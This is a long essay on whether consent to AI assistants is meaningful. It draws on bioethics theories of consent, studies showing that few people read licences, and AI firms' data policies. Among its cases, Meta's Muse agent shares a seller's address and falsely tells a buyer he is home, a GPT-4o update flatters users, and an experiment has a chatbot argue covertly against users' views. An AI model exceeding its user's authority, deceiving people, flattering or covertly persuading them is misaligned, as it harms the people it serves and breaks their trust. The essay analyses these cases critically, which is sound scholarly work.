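Bakos and colleagues estimated what it costs a seller to offer a better term from the price of maintenance and support, one of the more valuable things a licence can include. They put the cost of a year's support at about 20 per cent of the price of the software. At that cost, a fifth of shoppers would have to read the licence to give the seller a reason to include support, but only about one in a thousand opened it. With so few readers, shoppers could influence only terms that cost the seller almost nothing.

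The estimate of 20 per cent is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about two hundred for the argument to hold. Bakos and colleagues also checked whether shoppers were learning about licences elsewhere, by looking at visits to 25 news and review sites. In 148,552 shopping sessions, they found only three people who had opened pages with information about licence terms.

Careful readers also have to act on what they read. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, tested this with similar browsing records. Displaying the licence more prominently barely changed how many people read it, and those who read one-sided terms were as likely to buy as those who read fairer ones. Across a sample of 264 software licences, the average licence became longer and more favourable to the seller between 2003 and 2010, according to Public Citizen's *Marotta-Wurgler & Taylor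 on Changes in Consumer Standard Form Contracts*.

Fear of bad publicity may still restrain companies. Bakos and colleagues cite earlier studies that found many sellers' terms were less one-sided than they could have been, and accept that reputation might explain this. AI companies face this pressure too. King and colleagues recount that OpenAI let search engines index conversations users had shared, then removed the feature after a public backlash. But such publicity usually comes after people's data has been exposed, and it depends on somebody noticing.

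### What AI developers disclose

King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's written policies did not mention this, so the evidence for Amazon was a notice in its chatbot. Anthropic had previously trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but it announced in August 2025 that it would switch to an opt-out.

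The companies differed more in how long they kept chats. Anthropic kept them for thirty days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Google kept them for eighteen months by default, but for three years if human reviewers had read them. It warned users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely.

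Few people change a default like this. In a survey of 211 chatbot users that Tao and colleagues cite, 7 per cent had opted out of training. Some of the others may have been happy to contribute, but many participants misunderstood what opting out or asking for deletion would do. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues see as an appeal to guilt.

Businesses generally get better terms than individual users. King and colleagues found that developers typically did not train on enterprise customers' data unless the customer opted in. This difference undermines the argument from careful readers, which assumes that sellers cannot tell who reads the terms. A developer can reasonably expect a large company's lawyers to read the contract, and it can offer that company different terms from Helen's.

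Even a determined reader would have had trouble finding this information. To learn what OpenAI did with chats, the researchers had to consult six documents, four of which were FAQ pages. Most of the companies emailed customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the subsidiary ones.

The wording is also often vague. Tao and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the sentences in AI policies contained a word such as "might" or "sometimes". Some of that may be honest caution, since developers cannot always predict how a model will handle data. But it makes it harder for a regulator to hold the company to its promises, which is the only protection a privacy policy can give people who never read it. King and colleagues report that, by the time of their 2025 analysis, the FTC had made three companies delete personal data they had misused and the algorithms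 trained on it, but had taken no action over privacy against a large developer of language models.

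## How much a person must understand for consent to count

Almost nobody opens the terms of the software they install, and many people who join clinical trials misunderstand them. Whether their consent is still valid depends on how much a person must understand. Bioethicists have given several answers, and each has different implications for people who use AI assistants.

### The sceptical argument

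A short argument leads to the conclusion that most consent is worthless:

1. Consent is valid only if the person who gives it understands the material facts.
2. Most people who give consent do not understand the material facts.
3. Therefore, most consent is invalid.

The first premise is close to official doctrine. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, call it the "standard view" and find it in all the major statements of research ethics. The international CIOMS guidelines, for example, require researchers to explain 26 items to every participant and to ensure that the participant has "adequately understood" the information. The word "adequately" leaves room for partial understanding. Nobody expects a participant to know the exact probability of every side effect, and a rough idea of the most common and most serious ones might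 be enough.

The second premise depends on how many facts a person has to understand. In the trials that Nguyen and colleagues pooled, more than half of participants understood each fact, so the word "most" is not justified for any single fact. But someone in a placebo-controlled trial arguably needs to understand all nine main facts, from the purpose of the study to randomisation. If understanding one fact made a person no more likely to understand another, about 3 per cent of participants would understand all nine, which is the product of the nine percentages. Understanding one fact probably does make a person more likely to understand the others, but on these figures the share who understood all nine could not exceed 52 per cent, the share who understood randomisation.

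The conclusion is awkward because operating or experimenting on a competent adult without valid consent is usually a serious wrong. If the argument is sound, surgeons and researchers routinely wrong people who agreed to what was done and may have no complaint about it. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty 2020) adds that if no feasible reform would make people understand, requiring understanding would stop valuable treatment and research.

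Few experts act as if they believe this. Millum and Bromwich describe a 2019 study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt, who asked a panel of experts which facts people must understand before they can validly consent to biobank research, which uses stored tissue samples. The panel agreed on a list, then learned that a third of potential participants had not understood everything on it, even after a review and a second test. On several items, more than 30 per cent of the panel were unwilling to exclude the people who had failed. Many could not reconcile this with their own views on consent. Their discomfort is a reason to re-examine the argument's first premise, though it doesn't refute the argument.

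### Consent as authorisation

Faden and Beauchamp accept a version of that premise. On their account, a person gives informed consent in the moral sense when they intentionally authorise a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control. "Substantial" means less than full, and they reject the view that nobody ever gives true informed consent.

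Consent can satisfy an institution's rules without the person understanding what they agreed to. Under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not. If the patient had been told nothing, the consent was still valid as long as a reasonable person would have agreed.

This distinction explains how hospitals can lawfully continue their current practice, but it doesn't excuse them. Faden and Beauchamp treat real authorisation as the benchmark for judging the rules. They compare one set of rules with another rather than setting a pass mark, such as 80 per cent of patients understanding. Other things being equal, the better rules produce more real authorisations, reject fewer people who have given one, and accept fewer people who have not. Rule-makers may also consider what is fair to ask of professionals,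 but anyone who departs from the benchmark has to justify it.

Two cases from Millum and Bromwich are a problem for this view. In both, a researcher tells a participant that a drug has risks A and B and may have unknown risks, and the participant agrees to take it. In the first case, nobody yet knows that the drug also has risk C. In the second, the researcher knows about C but doesn't tell him. The participant understands the same things in both cases, but his consent seems valid only if the researcher didn't know about C either.

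Faden and Beauchamp can explain why his consent is invalid when the risk is hidden from him, since hiding it is a way of controlling his decision. They have more trouble explaining why his consent is valid when nobody knows about C, since C would have mattered to him and he doesn't understand it. They could reply that he knowingly accepted unknown risks. But that would mean a person can authorise something while ignorant of facts that would have changed their mind, and Faden and Beauchamp would then need to say how much ignorance is too much.

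### Consent as waiver

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, describe consent as a communicative transaction in which a person waives particular norms in a limited way. Ordinary norms forbid people to cut each other open, read each other's letters or spend each other's money. A patient who agrees to have her appendix out waives the norm against cutting for one surgeon and one operation, but the norms against lying to her and stealing her purse still apply.

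Because the waiver is limited, the patient doesn't need to hear everything about the operation. Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. They focus on whether the doctor and patient communicate well, which requires the doctor to be intelligible, relevant, accurate and honest, and they reject the picture of information as a parcel that the doctor hands over. They hope to see "the juggernaut of informed consent requirements" reduced.

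Dougherty reads Manson and O'Neill as still requiring a meeting of minds, in which the patient understands everything the doctor must disclose, including the risks and the alternatives. If he is right, a patient who misses one of these facts has not validly consented, and the sceptical argument applies to her after all. If doctors had to disclose fewer facts, such failures would be rarer, but they would still happen.

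The theory also has to explain why only the patient can waive the norm against cutting her. The obvious explanation is that the norm protects her control over her own body. This is very close to appealing to respect for autonomy, which Manson and O'Neill think does little to justify informed consent requirements.

### Consent as a fair transaction

Miller and Wertheimer (2011) reject the first premise in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*. Their examples are two depression trials, which the director of PRIM&R, an American research-ethics organisation, recounts in *From the Director: Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*.

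One trial compares two standard treatments with similar expected risks and benefits. The investigators explain clearly that chance will decide which treatment each patient gets, but some patients still believe that the doctor will pick the better one for them. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to reject these patients' consent, because the patients heard what they needed to know and freely chose to join a trial that should serve them about as well as ordinary care.

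The other trial compares an experimental antidepressant with a placebo. Here the same mistake invalidates consent, because a patient who makes it doesn't realise he may get no active treatment.

On this model, the more a person stands to lose, the more they have to understand. Miller and Wertheimer also want to be fair to investigators, who need to know in advance when they can rely on a participant's consent. They think it's unreasonable to demand rigorous tests of understanding in a low-risk study.

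PRIM&R's director thinks people should always know they are research subjects, however low the risk, because research aims at general knowledge and follows a fixed protocol. In *Two Models of Informed Consent*, Jansen (2022) imagines a willing participant who has had every opportunity to learn about a trial but doesn't want to learn about it. Enrolling her may be wrong if the researcher knows she is uninformed, and this is hard to explain with a theory that requires only a fair opportunity to learn.

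A deeper problem with the model as a defence of consent is that consent adds little protection under it. The patients' mistake in the first trial is harmless because both treatments are good, and their agreement did not make the treatments good. If consent is valid only when the terms are fair enough, someone has to judge the terms before anyone can tell whether the consent counts, and that judgement then protects the patient. In medical research, an ethics committee judges the terms, but Helen Marsh had only the company's word that her assistant's terms were fair.

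### Separating disclosure from understanding

Millum and Bromwich also reject the first premise, but they keep a strict duty of disclosure. They think disclosure and understanding have different purposes, so the facts a researcher must disclose can differ from the facts a participant must understand.

Disclosure is meant to stop one person from illegitimately controlling another's decision. A researcher must tell a participant something if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to his decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. Millum and Bromwich call withholding or misrepresenting such a fact "fraudulent disclosure". For example, a consent form might describe headache after a lumbar puncture as rare and trivial, when up to a third of patients get a spinal headache. The participant's consent is invalid if the truth would have changed his decision, even if the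 researcher only wanted to spare him worry.

Understanding is needed for a different reason. Without some of it, a person is not consenting at all. If a doctor asks to draw blood and the patient thinks she asked about the traffic, his "yes" gives her no permission. Millum and Bromwich say that he must understand that he is being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to permit. He doesn't have to understand the risks or the purpose, just as a person can lend a friend a car for an hour without knowing why the friend wants it. Context determines much of what he has permitted. A patient who lets a nurse "draw blood" has permitted a small sample from the arm, and a nurse who took two pints would be going beyond his consent.

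About a quarter of the trial participants in the pooled studies did not know that taking part was voluntary, and a person who doesn't know he can refuse has not understood how to exercise his right to do so. Some of them may have known when they consented and later forgotten. Even so, the number whose consent was invalid is unlikely to be small, although Millum and Bromwich conclude that it "may be quite small".

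Millum and Bromwich themselves raise the hardest case for this view. Billy has epilepsy that drugs do not control, and doctors invite him to join an early trial of a brain implant. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains the procedure, and he barely skims the consent form. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside, but he probably does not know how serious the risks are. On Millum and Bromwich's account, his consent may well be valid.

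They agree that it still seems wrong to enrol him, and they explain this by a separate duty to help people make good decisions, which grows stronger as the stakes rise. This duty is less stringent than the duty to obtain valid consent, so failing in it would be a lesser wrong than operating on Billy without his consent. Billy might disagree that the wrong is lesser if the operation damaged his brain. Dougherty would disagree too, because he argues that consent is invalid when someone gives it because they are not in a good enough position to decide, even if the other party has given all the help it can.

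### Three users of one assistant

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) proposes criteria for valid consent in computing. Among other things, people who consent must pay adequate attention, hold true beliefs about the other party, and not be misled by it. Three hypothetical people use an assistant that keeps a summary of every chat and draws on it in later ones. Their cases show what happens when these conditions aren't met.

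Helen pressed "I agree" without opening the policy, which mentions that the assistant remembers past chats, and she has never wondered whether it does. Owen Pryce signs up after the company has put a plain sentence about memory right above the button. His previous chatbot forgot each chat, so he glances past the sentence and assumes that this one does too. Farida Aziz signs up on a page where the company has written "Every chat starts fresh", knowing that this is false.

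| Is consent to the memory valid? | Helen, who did not read | Owen, who is mistaken | Farida, whom the company misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | No, unless she knowingly gave the company broad discretion | No | No |
| Manson and O'Neill | No | Probably not | No |
| Miller and Wertheimer | Yes, if she had a fair chance to find out and the stakes are low | Yes, if the stakes are low | No |
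| Millum and Bromwich | Probably not | Probably not | No |

Helen's consent to other things is more convincing. She turned on a switch marked "email", and she knows what it means for someone to read her email. The best argument that her click on the terms also counts as consent is that she agreed to whatever they contained. Faden and Beauchamp allow something like this, since a patient may authorise a doctor to make every decision about her treatment. Dougherty points out that people can consent to a surprise without knowing what it will be. But the patient knows that she is handing over her decisions, and people who consent to a surprise know that they are agreeing to one, whereas Helen was trying to get past a screen.

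A company's conduct can also undermine consent. Millum and Bromwich warn that researchers risk invalidating consent if they keep communicating in ways they know don't work when better ones are available. They also complain that research consent forms look like software terms, which people have learned to accept at a glance. The same criticism could apply to a company that puts an important fact behind a link, knowing that hardly anyone will open it.

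Owen's case depends partly on whether the memory is part of what he is permitting or only a further fact about it. Millum and Bromwich would ask which permissions he is giving. If the company needs his permission to keep what he says, he has to know he is giving it. If he knew about the memory but didn't know that a thief with his password could read it, they would accept his consent, though Faden and Beauchamp might not.

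On Miller and Wertheimer's fairness view, much depends on what Owen tells the assistant. If it remembers only that he likes an aisle seat, his mistake does him no harm. But if he tells it about an illness he has hidden from his wife, and it mentions the illness a month later while she is looking at the screen, the same mistake does serious harm. An investigator can estimate the risks of a trial before it begins, but the company cannot know what Owen will confide. It would therefore have to allow for the worst of what users are likely to say.

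Owen and Farida believe the same false thing and would get the same score on a comprehension test. But the company told Owen the truth and had no reason to think he had missed it. Millum and Bromwich say a doctor in this position is innocently mistaken about her patient's consent and may be ethically permitted to go ahead. The company that lied to Farida was not innocently mistaken, so this reasoning does not excuse it.

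Dougherty offers a principle that explains this. If one party has a duty to help another decide, and its breach of that duty explains the other's choice, it cannot use that choice to justify what it does next. In his example, a physician removes the prostate of a patient who signed the consent form only because the physician hadn't told him the operation would make him sterile. Similarly, the company cannot use Farida's click to justify what it does next if she clicked because of its lie. If she would have signed up anyway, the principle doesn't apply, although she could still complain that the company lied to her.

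### What each view would ask of an AI company

On all four views, the company must not tell Farida that her chats start fresh. It could follow this rule even if its users understood very little. Susser (2019) makes a related point about privacy notices in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*. He agrees that notice and choice mostly fails to protect people, but argues that the failure lies in the consent and that notices can be worth requiring for other reasons.

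Millum and Bromwich would also require the company to state each permission clearly when the user grants it, and to explain the other relevant facts in language users can follow. Users would then need to understand only a few points, such as "it remembers what you tell it" and "you can say no", and the company would have to make sure they did. This looks largely achievable, because in one trial, elderly volunteers who got quiz questions wrong scored well when they retook the quiz, and a company could ask about far fewer facts.

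To satisfy Manson and O'Neill, the company would have to ask the user, honestly and intelligibly, to waive each norm it wanted waived. Helen's four switches are a start, but she would need more, such as one for remembering and one for writing to people in her name. Any company can write clearly, but readers may still not understand. Even with the best form that Emanuel and colleagues tested, about a third of readers could not name the drug's most common risk.

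Miller and Wertheimer would ask the company to offer fair terms and to check users' understanding more carefully where a misunderstanding could do more harm. The company might not test anyone's understanding before the assistant read a calendar, but it would before the assistant could spend money. The terms could be fair even if a user didn't understand them, but the company would be judging that fairness itself unless a regulator or another outsider did.

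Faden and Beauchamp set the highest standard, under which the company would have to bring users to a substantial understanding of what they were authorising. Gutmann Koch (2024) wants the law to impose a similar duty on doctors, which would include making sure patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. The evidence suggests that a consent screen is unlikely to achieve this. Even cancer patients who had discussed a single trial with a nurse got some questions wrong.

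Their way of comparing rules is more useful to a company choosing between two sign-up processes. A quiz would stop some people who had not understood, but it would also turn away some who had understood and had no patience for quizzes. The company could measure how often each process lets through people who have not understood and how often it turns away people who have, and use both rates to choose between them.

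An AI company need not apply the same standard of consent to everything it does. Jansen argues that clinical care and clinical research need different models of consent. In care, a fair opportunity to learn the facts may be enough, whether or not the patient takes it. Research requires more, because researchers may use participants for ends other than the participants' own good. Some of what an AI company does resembles care, and some resembles research. A clear notice might be enough for a memory feature that only helps Owen with his own affairs. But before the company trained its models on what he had said about his illness, it would have to make sure he understood.

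## Consenting to an assistant that changes, acts on its own and influences its user

Even if Helen Marsh had read every document and passed a quiz on them before she pressed "I agree", what she understood that day could stop being true. A patient who consents to having her appendix out agrees to one short event, but Helen agreed to an arrangement that may last for years. In that time, the assistant may do things she didn't foresee, and its memory may let it draw new conclusions about her. The company may change the model or get a new owner. Using the assistant may also change Helen's own preferences.

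### Actions the user did not foresee

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, put a keyboard up for sale on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's new AI agent, handle the listing. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and didn't know about the visit (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

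It is less clear what Robb had authorised. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he had allowed Muse in advance to answer Marketplace messages but expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) reports that he told the *Guardian* he had entered his address as the pickup location but had not given Muse permission to share it with buyers. David Singleton of Meta, who contacted Robb, said that when the company looked into other reports of this kind, it repeatedly found that Muse had followed users' direct instructions, according to IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026).

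Robb's settings could reasonably look like permission to give the buyer the pickup address once a sale was agreed, since the buyer would need it to collect the item. But a reasonable person would also have told Robb that somebody was coming, and would not have told the buyer that Robb was at home, because that was false and permission to answer messages doesn't cover false answers.

Meta could have prevented this mistake, but no developer can list in advance everything an agent will do. Jenkins and colleagues point out that agents adapt to their context, may give different responses to the same request, and can behave differently when linked to other agents than they did in tests.

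### New inferences from memory

Solove's argument about combined data mainly concerned facts scattered among many companies. An assistant with a long memory creates the same problem inside one company. If it has stored n letters, it can compare n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten letters and 499,500 for a thousand. Most pairs reveal nothing, but the opportunities for inference grow much faster than the number of letters.

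In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on a user's past chats as well as facts it had explicitly saved. The programmer Simon Willison described one result in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025). He uploaded a photograph of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a "Half Moon Bay" sign to the background because he had mentioned that Californian town in earlier chats. The sign did no harm, but Willison had not expected old chats to affect the picture. In the same way, Helen's assistant could include a detail from her mother's hospital's letter in a message to a pupil's parents.

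Withdrawing consent may not undo this. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has already seen. OpenAI's new always-on agents, called dots, can share memory with ChatGPT. A user can turn the sharing off, but this doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received. Helen's assistant could likewise keep information from her emails after she turns off the email switch.

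### Changes to the model

Luka makes Replika, an app in which users create an AI companion. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, Luka stopped the companions from engaging in erotic role-play, which distressed many users. In *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), Reuters interviewed Travis Butterworth, who had turned to Replika out of loneliness during the pandemic. His companion, Lily Rose, had started as a friend and become a romantic partner. After the change, he called her a shell of her former self. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

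The restriction may well have protected some users, especially children. But it took away something that other users relied on and had not agreed to lose. Software terms usually allow the company to change the product. That permission legally covers a change like this one, but it doesn't show that any user had this change in mind when they accepted the terms.

Two years later, OpenAI mistakenly made a model too agreeable. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal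 that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it after a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked it.

OpenAI did not ask users before making the update or before withdrawing it. The product kept its name and terms, so someone asking for advice about an argument on 26 April had little reason to suspect that the assistant had changed.

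### A new owner

Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. Adult users' data will move with the platform, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court has not yet approved the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

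Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). In November the attorneys general of 42 states and territories objected to a proposed sale of users' chats, which include conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. Under the terms then proposed, the buyer would not have had to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS' PRIVATE CHATS* (2026).

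Character.AI replies that the data is going to a new owner that will run the service, not to a data buyer, and that it has to move if people are to keep their characters and chat histories. This is a fair answer to someone who still uses the service every day, but a poor one to someone who confided in a "therapist" two years ago, stopped using the app and never thought about who might own it next.

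The process also gave users little chance to refuse. The contract signed in November required a court order allowing the data to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI's promises about privacy and consent in that contract would expire when the sale closed. Anyone opposed to the sale had to file a written objection with the court in Delaware by 18 November, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Smirks and Pangs had existed for only five days by then, so no earlier privacy notice could have named it.

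### When the assistant shapes the user's approval

Butterworth went to Replika for company and came to want a romance. Helen's preferences may change less dramatically. After a year, she may no longer want to write to parents herself and may say she is glad she installed the assistant. The company could then cite her satisfaction as proof that her first consent was good enough, whatever she failed to understand at the time.

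The argument against this is about evidence:

1. Helen's later approval supports her first consent only if it is evidence that the arrangement suits her.
2. It is good evidence only if she would have been less likely to approve of an arrangement that didn't suit her.
3. An assistant can make users more likely to approve whether or not the arrangement suits them.
4. If it has done so, her approval cannot by itself confirm her first consent.

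Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose an assistant is good for half its users and bad for the other half. After a year, 80 per cent of the users it is good for approve of it, as do 20 per cent of those it is bad for. A user who approves then has an 80 per cent chance of being someone it is good for. Now suppose the assistant flatters its users, and half of those who would have disapproved approve instead. The approval rates rise to 90 and 60 per cent, and the chance that it is good for a user who approves falls to 90 ÷ (90 + 60), or 60 per cent. More users approve, but their approval is weaker evidence that the assistant is good for them. Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o, since the people who liked the update in the trial were judging a model that flattered them.

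Philosophers have long worried about this kind of satisfaction. In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster (1983) discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A preference is adaptive when someone comes to want only what is available, without choosing to change. If Helen has lost the habit of writing difficult letters, she may prefer the assistant's letters partly because it would be hard to start writing her own again.

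This argument could easily apply too widely. One of Helen's pupils might hate practising at eight and love the piano at fifteen, and few people would dismiss the pupil's gratitude just because the lessons helped to produce that love. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman (1991) distinguishes such cases roughly by asking whether the person would have resisted the change if they had paid attention to how it was happening. The pupil probably wouldn't have, but a user might well have if she had known that a company was adjusting the assistant's praise to keep her subscribed. Christman adds that whatever is shaping the preference must not also impair the person's reflection, so Helen couldn't settle the matter by asking the assistant.

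L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a difficulty for consent given on the first day. Some experiences teach people what nobody could have told them beforehand and also change what they care about. Paul's main real-life example is having a child, and the imaginary one is becoming a vampire. People can't decide by predicting how much they will enjoy such a life, since they can't yet imagine it and will have different values when they live it. Paul suggests that they can instead decide based on whether they want to find out who they will become.

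Booking trains won't transform Helen, but a companion might transform someone like Butterworth. That would not automatically invalidate his consent, because Paul is writing about rational choice, not permission, and patients validly agree to operations that change their lives. But a company designs the companion, profits from the user's attachment and can keep adjusting the software to increase it, whereas nobody has that kind of control over how parenthood changes a parent.

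### How far covert persuasion moves people

The size of the problem depends on how much assistants can influence people without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this under fairly realistic conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

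In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only when doing so would seem natural, and at most once per session. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, but one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey. The table gives the average shift towards the chatbot's side, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

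| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude index, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect on the index. One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten members of the group never encountered it. Being in that group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives an estimate for the people it reached:

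0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of the covert arguments doesn't fully explain the difference. People whose earlier chats had more openings for the arguments heard them more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

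These results are reassuring about a company that covertly adds political opinions to everyday chats, but less so about Helen's assistant, which chooses which trains to show her every time she travels and doesn't need the subject to come up first. Velez and colleagues also tested a case where the subject was certain to come up, by paying participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

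The main experiment may also understate how persuasive a determined company could make its chatbot. The researchers kept their instructions restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive material. However, members of the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

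Open persuasion can be powerful. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity. But people can argue or leave if they can see that an AI is trying to persuade them.

However, knowing that the other party is an AI may not make people more cautious. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to a language model, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. A label reading "You are talking to an AI" would therefore be a weak safeguard against the AI's influence.

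None of this settles whether influencing people without their consent wrongs them. The small effect is evidence about harm, but if Helen's assistant secretly argued against her political views for eight weeks, she could reasonably object that she had never agreed to it, even if her views had not changed.

### The comparison with a human assistant

People have always given other people open-ended authority. Suppose Helen hires a part-time secretary, Ruth, to deal with the parents and manage Helen's mother's appointments. Helen can't foresee everything Ruth will do. Ruth will draw conclusions from the letters she opens, her habits will change, and Helen will pick up some of her opinions. Hardly anyone would say this makes Helen's consent invalid, so it is fair to ask why the standard should be higher for software.

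The objection refutes the view that people can consent only to acts they foresee. But Helen can safely give Ruth vague instructions because other things limit what Ruth will do, and not all of those limits apply to an AI agent.

Ruth and Helen share many norms that neither would think to write down. For example, Ruth would not tell a buyer that Helen was at home when the house was empty. Language models have learned many such norms from human writing and often follow them well. But Helen has dealt with people all her life, so she has some idea where a sensible secretary might go wrong and much less idea where an agent might. Muse could negotiate a sale and write a convincing apology to the buyer, yet it did not tell its user that someone was coming to his home.

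Helen also knows what a secretary's job is and who pays for it. The company decides what her AI assistant's job is, and it may also want to train models on her chats or sell advertising. Ruth is one person influencing one employer, whereas OpenAI could try out a new personality on some of its users and look at their ratings. A company could also replace the assistant overnight with one that had the same name, voice and memories of Helen's letters, which no agency could do with Ruth.

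If Ruth gives out an address carelessly, she may lose her job or reputation, and she may be liable for damage she causes. That risk gives her a reason to be careful, which protects Helen whether or not she read Ruth's contract. An AI agent has no job or money to lose, so Helen must rely on the companies behind it. Jenkins and colleagues explain that this can be difficult because one task may involve a model, the software around it, outside tools and the user's own stored data, each controlled by someone different. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product for which a maker can be liable without fault, but a right to compensation is of limited use to someone who can't find out which company's component failed.

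Finally, Ruth can ask Helen when she is unsure, and would ring her before letting a stranger come to the house. An agent can do this too. Muse could have messaged Robb before it shared his address. According to Bot Mutiny, Muse later wrote, "I never asked for consent." It is hard to make an agent ask when it matters without asking so often that people stop reading its permission prompts.

Developers can make agents ask for approval at better times, and legislators can hold companies responsible for what agents do. With those changes, hiring Ruth would be a fairly good model for authorising an agent's actions, but still a poor one for consenting to a company's power to replace the assistant, sell its memories and adjust how it influences people. Legal duties of loyalty are meant to address the conflict of interest between the company and the user more directly.

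### What a better first notice could cover

Some of the five changes involve facts that a company knows when a user signs up, and others do not.

| What changes | What the company could tell users at the start | What it could not tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Which types of action the agent may take without asking | Every step it will choose |
| Inferences | That it combines what it remembers, and which uses the company rules out | Everything it will infer |
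| Model | That the model will change, and how the company will announce changes | How a future model will behave |
| Owner | What will happen to the data if the company is sold or goes bankrupt | Who the buyer will be, and what a court will allow |
| Preferences | Any influence the company intends, such as paid rankings | How the user will change, and whether their later approval will be independent |

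A better notice would help most with the assistant's actions. Meta could have written "Muse may give this to a buyer without asking you" beside the box where Robb typed his address. He could have understood that in seconds and left the box empty. Nobody could have warned him about everything Muse might do, but people can authorise a type of action without foreseeing each instance, as Helen would with Ruth.

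When an assistant has memory, a notice could cover how the company will use information better than what it will infer from it. A company can promise not to use health information for advertising or include it in messages to other people, even though it can't list in advance what it will learn from a thousand letters. Helen could understand that promise even if she never imagined what the letters revealed together.

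A company could only warn users in its first notice that the model or the owner might change. "We may update our models" was true of GPT-4o, but users would not have learned from it that an update could make the model flatter them. A person who clicks past that clause has probably not authorised every later change. The company would do better to ask for consent again after a major change, or to let users leave and delete their data before the change takes effect. Even these measures may fail in a bankruptcy, as the dispute over Character.AI's promise not to sell personal information shows.

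An initial notice is least useful for dealing with changes in the user's own preferences. A company should disclose if it ranks train journeys by commission or uses users' ratings to train its model. But Helen can't judge on the first day how a year of use will affect her, and by the end of the year the assistant may have influenced her judgement of it. To learn whether it has served her well, she would need evidence that doesn't come from the assistant or depend only on how satisfied she feels. For example, she could check what she paid for her journeys or ask a friend who has known her throughout the year.

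## People under pressure, people without full capacity and people who were never asked

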